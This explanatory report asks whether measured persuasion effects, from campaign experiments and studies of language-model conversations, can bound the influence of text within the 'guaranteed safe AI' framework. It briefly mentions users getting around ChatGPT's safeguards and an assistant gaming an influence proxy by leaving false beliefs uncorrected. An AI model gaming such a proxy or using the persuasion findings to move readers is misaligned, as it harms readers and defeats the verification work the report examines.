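# Can measured persuasion effects bound the influence of text?

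## What would it mean to put a bound on the influence of text?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe, prefer or do by means of messages. Scholars have argued about its power for at least a century. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence from real markets and elections, contrasts two early views. In 1922 Walter Lippmann saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, while in 1928 Edward Bernays defended propaganda, arguing that even distorted messages often inform. Experimenters have since measured the effects of persuasion by showing a message to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing the two groups. Since 2023, many of those messages have come from language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants.

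These experiments measure influence as the change in a stated outcome (a belief, an attitude or an action) that reading a text causes, compared with not reading it. A probabilistic bound on influence would limit the probability that this change exceeds a given size, under stated assumptions. For example, the bound might be that at most one in a thousand of the messages an assistant writes about vaccines lowers its readers' willingness to get vaccinated by more than two points.

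AI safety researchers have a reason to want such a bound: an assistant that only writes to people can do damage only through what readers then believe or do. A reader might trust a wrong dosage, send money or give up a treatment. A guarantee that the assistant's words are safe therefore needs some claim about readers, however tightly the developer controls the words.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers certify aircraft and nuclear plants against stated failure rates, and some AI researchers want to do the same for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with that aim. It argues that current testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

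The framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee that others can audit. In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each pair of system and world model a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that score. For a chat assistant, the action is a message, and the state has to include what is in the reader's mind.

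The guarantee can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification on every input. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which means the true probability is no higher than the stated one. The definition also allows an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value as the computer keeps running. But Dalrymple and colleagues, who rank verifiers from 0 to 10, want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee, which means knowing at any moment how much remains unchecked. They place a standardised set of tests at level 2.

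All of this holds only relative to the world model. According to a footnote in the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand and each step is one message to one reader, the assured probability falls to about 37 percent after a thousand messages, which is a small number of messages for a public assistant.

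### Where the readers come in

Without a world model, a verifier can still check relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a system ever produces a certain kind of text in response to a given prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, bounds the probability that a model's output is harmful. There are too many possible outputs to enumerate, and if a model rarely gives harmful answers, ordinary sampling usually yields a lower bound of zero. The method therefore steers generation towards harmful text to get a tighter bound. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) does something similar for whole conversations, where a per-turn guarantee decays exponentially when multiplied over many turns.

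These bounds apply to text, so somebody has to decide beforehand which texts count as harmful. That decision depends on assumptions about how readers respond to what they read. A specification about outcomes would have to state those assumptions explicitly.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a developer who wants a chatbot never to give "harmful" advice. They write that a robust formal version of this rule would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts in complicated ways. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black box. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

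It also seems "dubious" to them to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose nondeterminism, in the sense computer scientists use for automata. The world model lists possible behaviours, each of which may itself involve probabilities, rather than predicting what a person will do. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour listed.

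That constrains the model, but the difficulty is now in choosing the set of readers. If the set includes a reader who does whatever a text suggests, hardly any useful text about medicines, money or knots will pass. If it leaves that reader out, the guarantee depends on the empirical claim that such readers don't exist or are very rare.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, defends the general strategy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly put a temperature below 50 without predicting the exact value. In formal methods, this is called a sound overapproximation. But she does not think the strategy extends to chatbots. She thinks it suits domains with solid science and is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out through something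 like the law of large numbers. She considers natural language too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. One commenter under the post rightly asked for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

The agenda has since developed along the lines she set out. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lists cryptographic libraries, medical-device controllers, energy grids and epidemiology among its possible applications, but no chat assistants. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that quantitative techniques as a class cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems with current models and methods.

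### Measured effects as a model of the reader

However, experimenters have collected a lot of data on how text affects people. The proposal is to use measured persuasion effects as the empirical part of the world model, which would not require explaining why a reader changes her mind. If experimenters have tested hundreds of messages on tens of thousands of people, and support for a policy almost never moved by more than a few points, the world model could include only readers who move about that much, with a stated probability of being wrong.

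There are two reasons to think measured persuasion effects could supply such a bound. First, experiments on groups produce the kind of average that Ammann's exception allows for. No one can say what a given voter will do after reading a leaflet, but the average across ten thousand voters is quite stable. Second, experiments make the comparison a specification needs. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, and a randomly assigned control group that doesn't read the message provides that baseline.

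But a bound based on past tests may fail when conditions change, a worry that Dalrymple and colleagues raise about test drives. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without a human stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that it stays in the same conditions. Other drivers may learn to treat autonomous cars more aggressively, however, and the earlier miles would then no longer be a reliable guide to the failure rate. Results from persuasion experiments likewise depend on who wrote the messages and who read them, so they may not hold if either changes.

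### Four things one might bound

"How far text moves its readers" is ambiguous. Write d(i, m) for the effect of message m on reader i, meaning that reader's outcome after reading the message minus what it would have been without it. There are at least four different quantities someone might want to keep small:

- The average shift in a population: the mean of d(i, m) over all readers of one message.
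- The shift in one reader: d(i, m) for a particular person, or the share of people for whom it exceeds some size.
- The effect of the strongest message: the largest average shift that any message within the writer's reach would produce.
- The probability of a rare severe outcome: how much more often something terrible happens, such as a suicide or an act of violence, among people who read the text than it would have among the same people otherwise.

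Which effect a bound should cover depends on who needs it. An election authority presumably cares most about the average shift across voters, since votes add up. A doctor whose patient talks to a chatbot every night cares about the effect on that patient. Anyone facing a writer who produces a thousand drafts and keeps the most persuasive one needs a bound on the effect of that draft, not the average draft.

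A bound on one of these does not carry over to the rest. An average shift of 3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that every reader moved by 3 points, or that one in twenty moved by 60 and the others did not move. The average alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, and no one can observe the individual effect directly because the same person cannot both read and not read the text. The severe outcome is even harder to measure because it lies in the tail of the distribution of effects, its rare and extreme end. Suppose a text leads one reader in 100,000 to do something disastrous. An experiment with 1,250 readers would have only about a 1 percent chance of including even one such person, but the same text would produce about a thousand disasters if 100 million people read it.

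The average shift is what experiments measure best. The guarantee people want from a chat assistant is mostly about the other three.

### Influence is not harm

Even a good bound on influence would not be a bound on harm, because a large influence can do little harm and a small one can do a lot.

Large influence can be harmless or welcome. A notice that a museum closes on Mondays may shift its readers' beliefs by 60 points without harming anyone. If a forager thinks a poisonous mushroom is edible, an assistant that correctly identifies it from a photograph should change his mind completely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that in the simplest economic models, where readers are rational and update their beliefs correctly, persuasive communication cannot make its receivers worse off. Readers can be harmed when they fail to discount for the sender's motives. The survey describes research on stock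 analysts whose firms also sell banking services to the companies they rate, which biases the analysts towards "buy". Whether their recommendations led to a bad trade depended on the reader. Large investors ignored them, while small investors took them at face value and bought.

A small influence can matter a great deal. The survey reports that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by about half a percentage point in the towns that got it. That is a small effect by any standard in this literature, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by a much smaller margin of 537 votes out of almost six million.

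Moving from influence to harm requires an account of how bad each outcome is, and compared with what. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one in an appendix, where each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1 and the situation gets a default utility, the level one would normally expect. An event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. For example, suppose the default for a patient is 0.8. If a text persuades her to drop her medication and she ends at 0.5, when she would have stayed at 0.8 without it, the text has harmed her. Another patient with the same default is already at 0.3, and a text lifts him to 0.5 also. He is still below the default, but if no alternative text would have done better, the text has not harmed him. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that filling in the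 utilities for a complex world would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

One could instead use influence itself as a proxy for harm, with a rule such as "never shift an opinion by more than 3 points". The paper's warning about proxies applies here. A measure that tracks harm well enough in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system optimises against the measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. An assistant could follow the 3-point rule by leaving false beliefs uncorrected, and it could still cause harm through repeated shifts of 2.9 points.

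### How experimenters measure influence

Suppose a researcher recruits 2,500 people and randomly assigns half of them to read a short article in favour of a congestion charge. The other 1,250 are the control group. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so any later difference between them is due to the article or to luck. Everyone then rates their agreement with the charge from 0 to 100, and the readers average 53 while the control group averages 50. The difference of 3 points is the average treatment effect.

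The effect is 3 percentage points, which here means three points on an agreement rating. Ratings can rise slightly without anyone changing sides. If the researcher had instead asked people how they would vote, and support had risen from 40 to 43 percent, the effect would also be 3 percentage points, but the points would measure the share of people in support.

Many papers report effects in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If the ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 25, the 3-point effect is 3/25, or 0.12 standard deviations. On a topic where people agree more closely and the standard deviation is 10, the same effect would be 0.3 standard deviations. A bound in standard deviations therefore tells us little about votes unless we also know the standard deviation in points.

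The estimate is uncertain too. With 1,250 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 25 × √(2/1250), or 1 point, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points.

The example is a survey experiment, in which people read the message because the researcher asks them to and report their views a few minutes later. In a field experiment, people receive the message in ordinary life, such as by mail or at their door, and researchers record what they do where possible. Campaign researchers in the United States can check turnout in public records, which avoids the bias in self-reported voting. DellaVigna and Gentzkow limit their review mainly to field outcomes for this kind of reason. However, many people in a field experiment never see the message. A survey experiment is closer to the situation of someone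 reading an assistant's answer to their question, though it is a poor guide to what that person will do next week.

One article is one article. Suppose the researcher tests twenty different ones, each with its own 2,500 people, and the twenty estimates average 3 points with a standard deviation of 2.2. Some of that scatter is luck, since twenty tests of one identical article would also disagree. A random-effects meta-analysis is a method of pooling studies that separates the two sources. It assumes that each message has its own true effect, drawn from a distribution, and that each estimate adds sampling noise on top. The variances add up, so with a standard error of 1:

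2.2² = τ² + 1²

which gives a τ (tau) of about 2 points. This is the true-effect spread, the standard deviation of the real effects once the noise is gone. For a bound it is at least as important as the average. The twenty tests pin the average down to roughly 2 to 4 points, yet a message whose real effect is 6 or 7 would be nothing strange in this population. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new message should fall, has to be wider than the confidence interval for that reason.

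### The persuasion rate

Field studies have a further problem of units, because the share of people who receive a message varies enormously from one study to the next, and so does the share who would have done the thing anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow therefore convert results where they can into a persuasion rate: among people who receive the message and are not already persuaded, the percentage who change their behaviour. The formula is

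$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

where $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who receive the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would act if there were no message. When $y_0$ is unknown they use $y_C$ in its place.

Their example is a mailing that urges people to vote and raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. If 10 percent of the treatment group got the mailing and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway, then f = 100 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), a persuasion rate of 50 percent. The same conversion narrows the gap between media studies with very different raw effects. The half-point effect of Fox News becomes a rate of 11.6 percent. Free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* raised the self-reported Democratic vote share by 11.2 points, which becomes a rate of 20 percent.

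Estimates of the rate can be too low or too high. When a study does not record who received the message, the survey assumes that everyone in the treatment group did and no one in the control group did. This makes the result a lower bound on the rate, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. The econometricians Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual measure often overstates the causal rate, which they define as the probability of acting with the message among people who would not have acted without it.

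The choice of unit matters when bounding an assistant's influence. In the mailer example, the effect is 1 point across everyone the campaign targeted, 10 points among those who got the mailer, and 50 percent among those who got it and would otherwise have stayed at home. Someone reading an assistant's answer has received the message, so a bound that applied the campaign-wide 1 point to that reader would be too low by a factor of ten, even before accounting for any differences between AI and mailers.

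## How much do political advertisements and campaign messages change votes and opinions?

Election campaigns are probably the first place to look for measurements that could bound the influence of text, because they produce many messages, each meant to achieve a specific result, and researchers have tested hundreds of them on randomly chosen people. In surveys, one advertisement typically moves support for a candidate by one or two points. In general elections, the measured effect on which candidate people choose is close to zero. Both results hold only under certain conditions, and the near-zero estimate is less precise than it sounds.

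### Field experiments on vote choice

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 existing studies of campaign mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising in the United States, most of them randomised, and added nine of their own. They conclude that the best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in a general election is zero. In the existing studies, the average effect of messages delivered within two months of election day was 0.13 percentage points of the vote (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). They estimate that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or one in 175 on the most optimistic estimate. Where they could, they used the effect on people who received the contact, so unanswered doors do not dilute the figure.

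That average depends mostly on a single mail experiment, which had an effect of 0.01 points and gets about 70 percent of the weight because pooling gives more weight to more precise estimates. Without that experiment, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. Many of the other estimates are very noisy, and those for canvassing and phone calls range from −30 to +24 points.

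Kalla and Broockman ran their own experiments in 2015 and 2016 because the evidence on face-to-face contact was weak. They worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. Voters first took an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with the canvass. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and gave those who answered either a political message or a placebo message. The analysis compared only people who had answered the door, so everyone in the treatment group had received the message.

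In the randomised experiments measured within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020. One standard deviation of the vote is 50 points in an evenly split race, so this is about −0.25 points, give or take 2. The canvassers were evidently competent, since they had raised support for their candidate in Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points the year before.

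Effects did appear in two circumstances, the first of which was early contact. When campaigns reached voters more than two months before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was 2.13 points, although the interval (−0.20 to 4.45) just includes zero. In the few cases where researchers measured the same voters again later, these gains had faded by election day.

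In late August and early September 2016, Working America's canvass raised support for the Democrat in Ohio's Senate race by about 6 points. In the last weeks of the campaign, the organisation ran the same programme in the state again, and the estimated effect was −0.8 points. The later estimate is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing changes over time, not from a randomised trial. But a bound fitted to the October results would have been too low for the effect measured in August.

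The other circumstance is when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and a campaign works unusually hard to find the voters it will bother. In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who said they were pro-choice. Many of them believed the Republican senator was pro-choice too, and the mailer told them he was not consistently so. The effect was 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. In North Carolina in 2016, an organisation's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor for backing a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to react well to the flyer and white voters badly, so the organisation took many white voters off its lists.

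Kalla and Broockman warn that these cases could be flukes, given how many other results are null. They are more confident in their guide for campaigners. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* reports that in one state, targeting guided by early experiments won 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. That is a big difference in a literature where the average effect is zero, though it comes from one organisation in one year.

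### Single advertisements in surveys

Survey experiments suit the narrower question of how far a single advertisement moves stated opinions. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people. The experiments shared the same design and ran in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, the polling firm YouGov supplied a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. Some watched one or two current campaign advertisements, and the control group watched an advertisement for car insurance.

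Ratings of the targeted candidate moved in the intended direction by 0.049 points on a five-point scale (standard error 0.020), a little over 1% of the scale's four-point range. Voting intention moved by 0.7 percentage points (standard error 0.7), which is not distinguishable from zero. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for people in battleground states and elsewhere, and for attacks and praise.

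Coppock and colleagues also report that true effects varied across experiments, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.07 scale points, and of 2 percentage points on the vote. These estimates are rough. Tests for any real variation gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.07, so the data are also compatible with every advertisement having the same effect. Coppock and colleagues conclude that their distribution excludes large persuasive effects, which seems fair by the standards of a presidential campaign. But if true effects on the vote were normally distributed with a mean of 0.7 points and a standard deviation of 2, about one advertisement in forty would move the vote by more than 4.6 points, and a safety guarantee might have to account for those advertisements.

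The same data show how badly selective publication can distort such a distribution. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidate ratings, readers would have seen four of the 59. In one, the advertisement moved ratings more than half a scale point in the intended direction, and in the other three, the advertisements backfired.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, avoided this problem by obtaining data from every experiment that Swayable had run on candidate videos in the 2018 and 2020 elections, whatever the result. Swayable is a company that tests advertisements for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns before they air. The data covered 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, in 146 experiments with about 500,000 participants. Several of the paper's authors had a financial interest in Swayable, but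 the academics were free to publish whatever they found.

Participants watched either a campaign video or a public service announcement, such as one about texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The percentage points in the results are therefore points on that scale, although converting the ratings into votes gave similar figures. "Downballot" means any race below the presidency.

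| Elections | Average effect, in points (95% interval) | True-effect spread τ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.0) |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.5) | 0.5 (0.0 to 0.9) |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 (0.7 to 1.0) | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |

The paper's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5.

This is the best dataset on political advertising for building a bound, because nobody chose the experiments by their results and there are enough of them to estimate τ. But a range estimated from one election may not hold for another. If true effects follow a normal curve, about 95 percent of the 2020 presidential advertisements had effects between 0.2 and 1.5 points. That range would not have covered even the *average* advertisement of 2018, although the company, the method and the political side were the same and only the election was different. Pooling more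 advertisements from 2020 would have narrowed the range without making it fit 2018 any better.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried to predict which advertisements would persuade. Research assistants coded each video for tone, messenger, emotional appeal, production quality, use of facts and other features. Of the 39 associations the researchers examined, only one was significant and in the same direction in every election where they could test it. "Pushier" advertisements did better in both sets of 2020 races, but only on how favourably people rated the candidate. A campaign that wants its best advertisement therefore has to test several. A verifier would have the same difficulty, since it could not infer from a new message's tone or emotion whether the message is weak or strong.

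The archive covers videos from only one side of American politics, and for most of the experiments Swayable kept no record of people who dropped out after seeing an advertisement. Where the researchers could check, about 4 percent had dropped out, with little sign that the advertisements were the cause. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside the survey, where viewers are not paid to watch and election day may be months away. When they simulate real campaigns, they scale the survey results down to match an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per vote gained.

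### Whole campaigns

One advertisement is a tiny share of what a voter sees. A prominent pollster compared experiments that test a single advertisement to feeding one group a single potato chip and then checking whether their health had changed. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) answered this objection by testing an entire digital campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It withheld all the advertisements from a randomly chosen group. Among everyone else, people whom the platforms could identify saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

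The analysis covers just under 2 million voters, about 1.7 million of them assigned to receive the campaign. Acronym had picked people it thought persuadable, who had middling scores in a model that predicted support for Trump and mostly paid little attention to politics. The experiment measured whether they voted, because public records show turnout but not the choice of candidate. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many people changed their minds about Trump.

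On average, turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. It rose by 0.4 points among people the model classified as favoring Biden and fell by 0.3 among those classified as favoring Trump. The 0.7-point difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.036). Facebook reported matching only about 60 percent of the assigned voters to accounts. If the advertisements affected only those people, the interval for them would be wider, from about −0.5 to 0.3 points. This is still a very small effect for 754 advertisements.

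*Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* makes five corrections to details such as the month in which Acronym spent the most, and none affects a conclusion. In *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the published estimates from the original data and code. They then reanalysed the data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how effects differ between kinds of people, and found a larger, statistically significant average effect on turnout.

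Geissler and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the method and do not dispute the original findings. The original regression probably deserves more trust, since Aggarwal and colleagues registered it before they saw the final turnout data. But the interval of about a quarter of a point either side reflects only chance in who got the advertisements. A bound based on that interval alone would be too tight, because it would leave out uncertainty from the choice of statistical model.

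Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested the effect of removing political advertisements. Working with Meta, which owns both platforms and had no power to block the results, they recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. For the last six weeks of the campaign, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with non-political ones. The control group on Facebook saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week, and the most exposed 1 percent saw 175 or more.

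The researchers named nine main outcomes in advance, including political knowledge, hostility to the other party, belief that the election was legitimate, turnout and vote choice. After correcting for the number of tests, they detected no change in any of them. On the five attitude and knowledge scales for which they summarise the precision of their estimates, the intervals exclude effects above 0.043 standard deviations.

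The estimate for votes is much less precise. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing all the advertisements, compared with seeing none, gained the viewer's own party 2.0 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. Someone who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes, so at the upper limit about 2 people in 100 would have switched sides. The interval is also consistent with a return of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising. They cite an earlier estimate of about 6 for television, so Facebook advertisements could have been several times as cost-effective as television and still have produced this "null" result.

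A second group of Facebook users lost only the list-targeted advertisements, which advertisers aimed using their own data, such as customer lists and records of website visitors, or at people Facebook's algorithm judged similar. These made up 62 percent of all political advertisements in the control group. Removing them seemed to raise Trump's net vote by 2.7 per 100 people. This effect was significant on its own (p = 0.007), but not after correction for the many outcomes tested (adjusted value 0.158).

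Allcott and colleagues think, with good reason, that the apparent change in votes was probably due to chance. Removing all political advertisements, including the list-targeted ones, did not have the same effect. The apparent change came mainly from people who would have seen relatively few advertisements, and participants' opinions of Trump did not change along with their votes.

The results also depend on what the removed advertisements were for. Among presidential advertisements, 46 percent asked for donations and only 26 percent tried to persuade, and most went to people who already supported the party. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the advertising Americans got in 2020, but weaker evidence about what a feed full of persuasion aimed at undecided readers would do. The volunteers were also unusual, since roughly one in 200 of the 14.6 million Facebook users invited completed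 the first survey, according to Allcott and colleagues, though the researchers weighted the sample to resemble all users.

### Where persuasion is easier

The near-zero average is for general elections. For ballot measures, where citizens vote directly on a proposal, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. For primaries, where members of one party compete, the average was 4.5 points. They call both effects clearly significant, but the interval for primaries, from −1.4 to 10.4, includes zero. Individual estimates vary widely. One experiment with automated calls found an effect of 0.4 points, while one with calls from volunteers or staff found 18.6, with an interval from 3 to 34.

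Ordinary text about a policy, a product or an unfamiliar person has more in common with these contests than with a presidential race. The general-election average is therefore too low a starting point for a bound on the influence of such text.

Studies of whole media sources, such as the studies of Fox News and the *Washington Post* that DellaVigna and Gentzkow survey, also find larger effects. Aggarwal and colleagues mention a more recent experiment in which researchers paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The viewers then gave less conservative answers about public health and the incoming Democratic administration.

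Another experiment from the 2020 election had people deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts for six weeks. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports that leaving Facebook may have reduced net votes for Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. A news channel or social network supplies a large part of what someone hears about politics for weeks or years, while an advertisement is one item among hundreds. An assistant that a person consults every day is probably more like a news channel than an advertisement.

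There is less evidence from outside the United States, and it hints at larger effects in some places. Allcott and colleagues compare their result with a study of Facebook advertisements about incumbents' performance in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. The Mexican study implies 23 votes gained per 1,000 advertisements shown, against 0.35 in their own experiment. Its estimate has a standard error of 14, so the true figure could be as low as zero or as high as 50.

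A null result also cannot rule out a tiny effect that could still decide an election. Bush won Florida in 2000 by about 0.01 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman's estimate for a single contact is among the most precise in this literature, yet its interval extends to 0.55 points, more than fifty times that margin. They also acknowledge that most of these experiments measure only one contact. Many effects too small to detect individually might add up to one that matters.

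### Why the effects are small, and where the reasons apply

Whether these findings bound the influence of other text depends on why campaign messages have so little effect. Researchers have offered several explanations, and some apply to other kinds of text better than others.

The most familiar explanation for small effects in general elections is party loyalty. The ballot shows each candidate's party, most voters prefer one party, and their views on issues increasingly match it, so few voters have opinions that pull them both ways. Primaries and ballot measures lack party labels to separate the options, which is consistent with the larger effects found there. In the North Carolina canvass, canvassers also left literature about two other races at the same doors, and the significant effects appeared in the nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court.

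However, loyalty may explain less of voters' resistance to persuasion than it seems to. By October, most voters have already heard what a campaign could tell them about a presidential candidate, so hearing it again gives them no good reason to change their minds. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tested this idea in four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election, with 291 messages and 113,742 participants. People moved more when the message concerned a candidate they knew less about, and messages with more information persuaded more. Some participants turned against their own party's candidate. Loyalty alone would not explain these results, which suggest that voters are hard to persuade partly because they are already informed, and not because they ignore what they read.

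Competing messages are a third reason. In earlier experiments, people who heard both sides of an argument were much less affected by how either side framed it. The idea is that voters already have both sides' arguments in mind, so one more mention adds little. Opponents' replies don't cancel out the message in an experiment that randomises individuals, because the other campaign doesn't know who is in the treatment group and so can't target replies at them.

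Saturation seems less likely to be the cause. Most voters in Kalla and Broockman's 2016 experiments had no visit from any other canvasser trying to persuade them, and in the 2016 surveys advertisements worked about as well in battleground states as elsewhere, even though people in battleground states see far more of them. In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue that experiments which isolate one element of a campaign from the noise of real politics probably overstate its effect in the field.

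Finally, many people barely look at the advertisements. In Acronym's campaign, about half of the videos played for at least two seconds with at least half the picture visible, and about 1 percent of the promoted news advertisements on Facebook drew a click. But inattention can't explain the null results from door-to-door canvassing, where someone spoke to the voter in person, or why survey participants, who had to sit through the advertisement, moved by only a point or two.

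Someone who asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together, or what a proposed change to the local sewer charge would mean, lacks almost everything that protects a voter in October from persuasion. She will read the answer because she asked for it. She has no party line to follow on drug interactions, she knows little about the subject, and quite possibly nobody else will give her a second view. If she asks about a presidential candidate she has followed for years, she has most of those protections again, and the small effects in this literature become a reasonable guide to how much the answer might influence her.

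The near-zero figure can therefore help set a bound only for text on subjects where readers are already informed and committed. For less familiar subjects, the ballot-measure average of about 3 points is a better starting point. Even that may be too low, since it comes mostly from mailers and doorstep visits that voters had not asked for.

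## How much do language models change opinions?

In survey experiments on policy questions, a conversation with a language model moves people's agreement by about 9 points on a 0–100 scale, several times the typical effect of a campaign advertisement on support for a candidate. The difference may not be due entirely to AI, because most of the model experiments measure opinions on policies, while most of the advertising experiments measure opinions of candidates whom voters already know well. A bound based on these results has to separate the effect of using a language model from the effect of the topic.

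### From written messages to conversations

The first experiments gave people a text to read. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Messages written by a model changed attitudes about as much as messages written by ordinary people. Although the paper came out in 2025, it used models from the GPT-3 generation. Other studies from 2023 and 2024 used GPT-3 or GPT-4 in much the same way, with one message per reader.

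This was fairly good news for setting a bound, because if a model writes about as persuasively as a person, decades of measurements on human messages also provide some evidence about models.

But people mostly use assistants by talking to them, and a chatbot can answer a reader's own objections, which might make it more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared generic messages with customised ones and with interactive exchanges on controversial American issues. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic messages. A much larger British study then found that conversation does increase persuasion.

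### The British experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three survey experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, that tested 19 models on 707 political positions. The paper's figure of 76,977 participants is the number of responses, which came from 42,357 people, some of whom took part in more than one experiment.

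The participants were British adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each was randomly assigned one position, for example that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated the policy on three 0–100 scales (whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences) and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with a model instructed to argue for the position. They had to stay for at least two turns and could stay for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, although their pay would have been the same if they had left early. Then they rated the policy on the three scales again.

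Nearly everyone in the control group also chatted with a model, but about something non-political, such as dogs or working from home. In the first experiment, a fifth of the control group read a non-political text instead. This is a good control for a bound because it separates the effect of the argument from any effect of spending ten minutes with a chatbot and answering the same questions twice.

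Across all conditions, the average effect was 9.4 percentage points on the agreement scale. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 15.2 points. Part of the effect remained a month later.

Two groups read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. The message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. For the later GPT-4.5, the message moved agreement by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that conversation is substantially more persuasive, and the samples are large enough that the difference is hardly in doubt. They note that this finding contrasts with the smaller studies, including that of Argyle and colleagues.

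The cause of the difference is less clear. A seven-turn conversation contains much more text than a 200-word message and takes longer, so some of the extra 3 points may come from the amount of argument rather than the exchange itself. An article as long as the chatbot's combined replies would have been a useful third condition.

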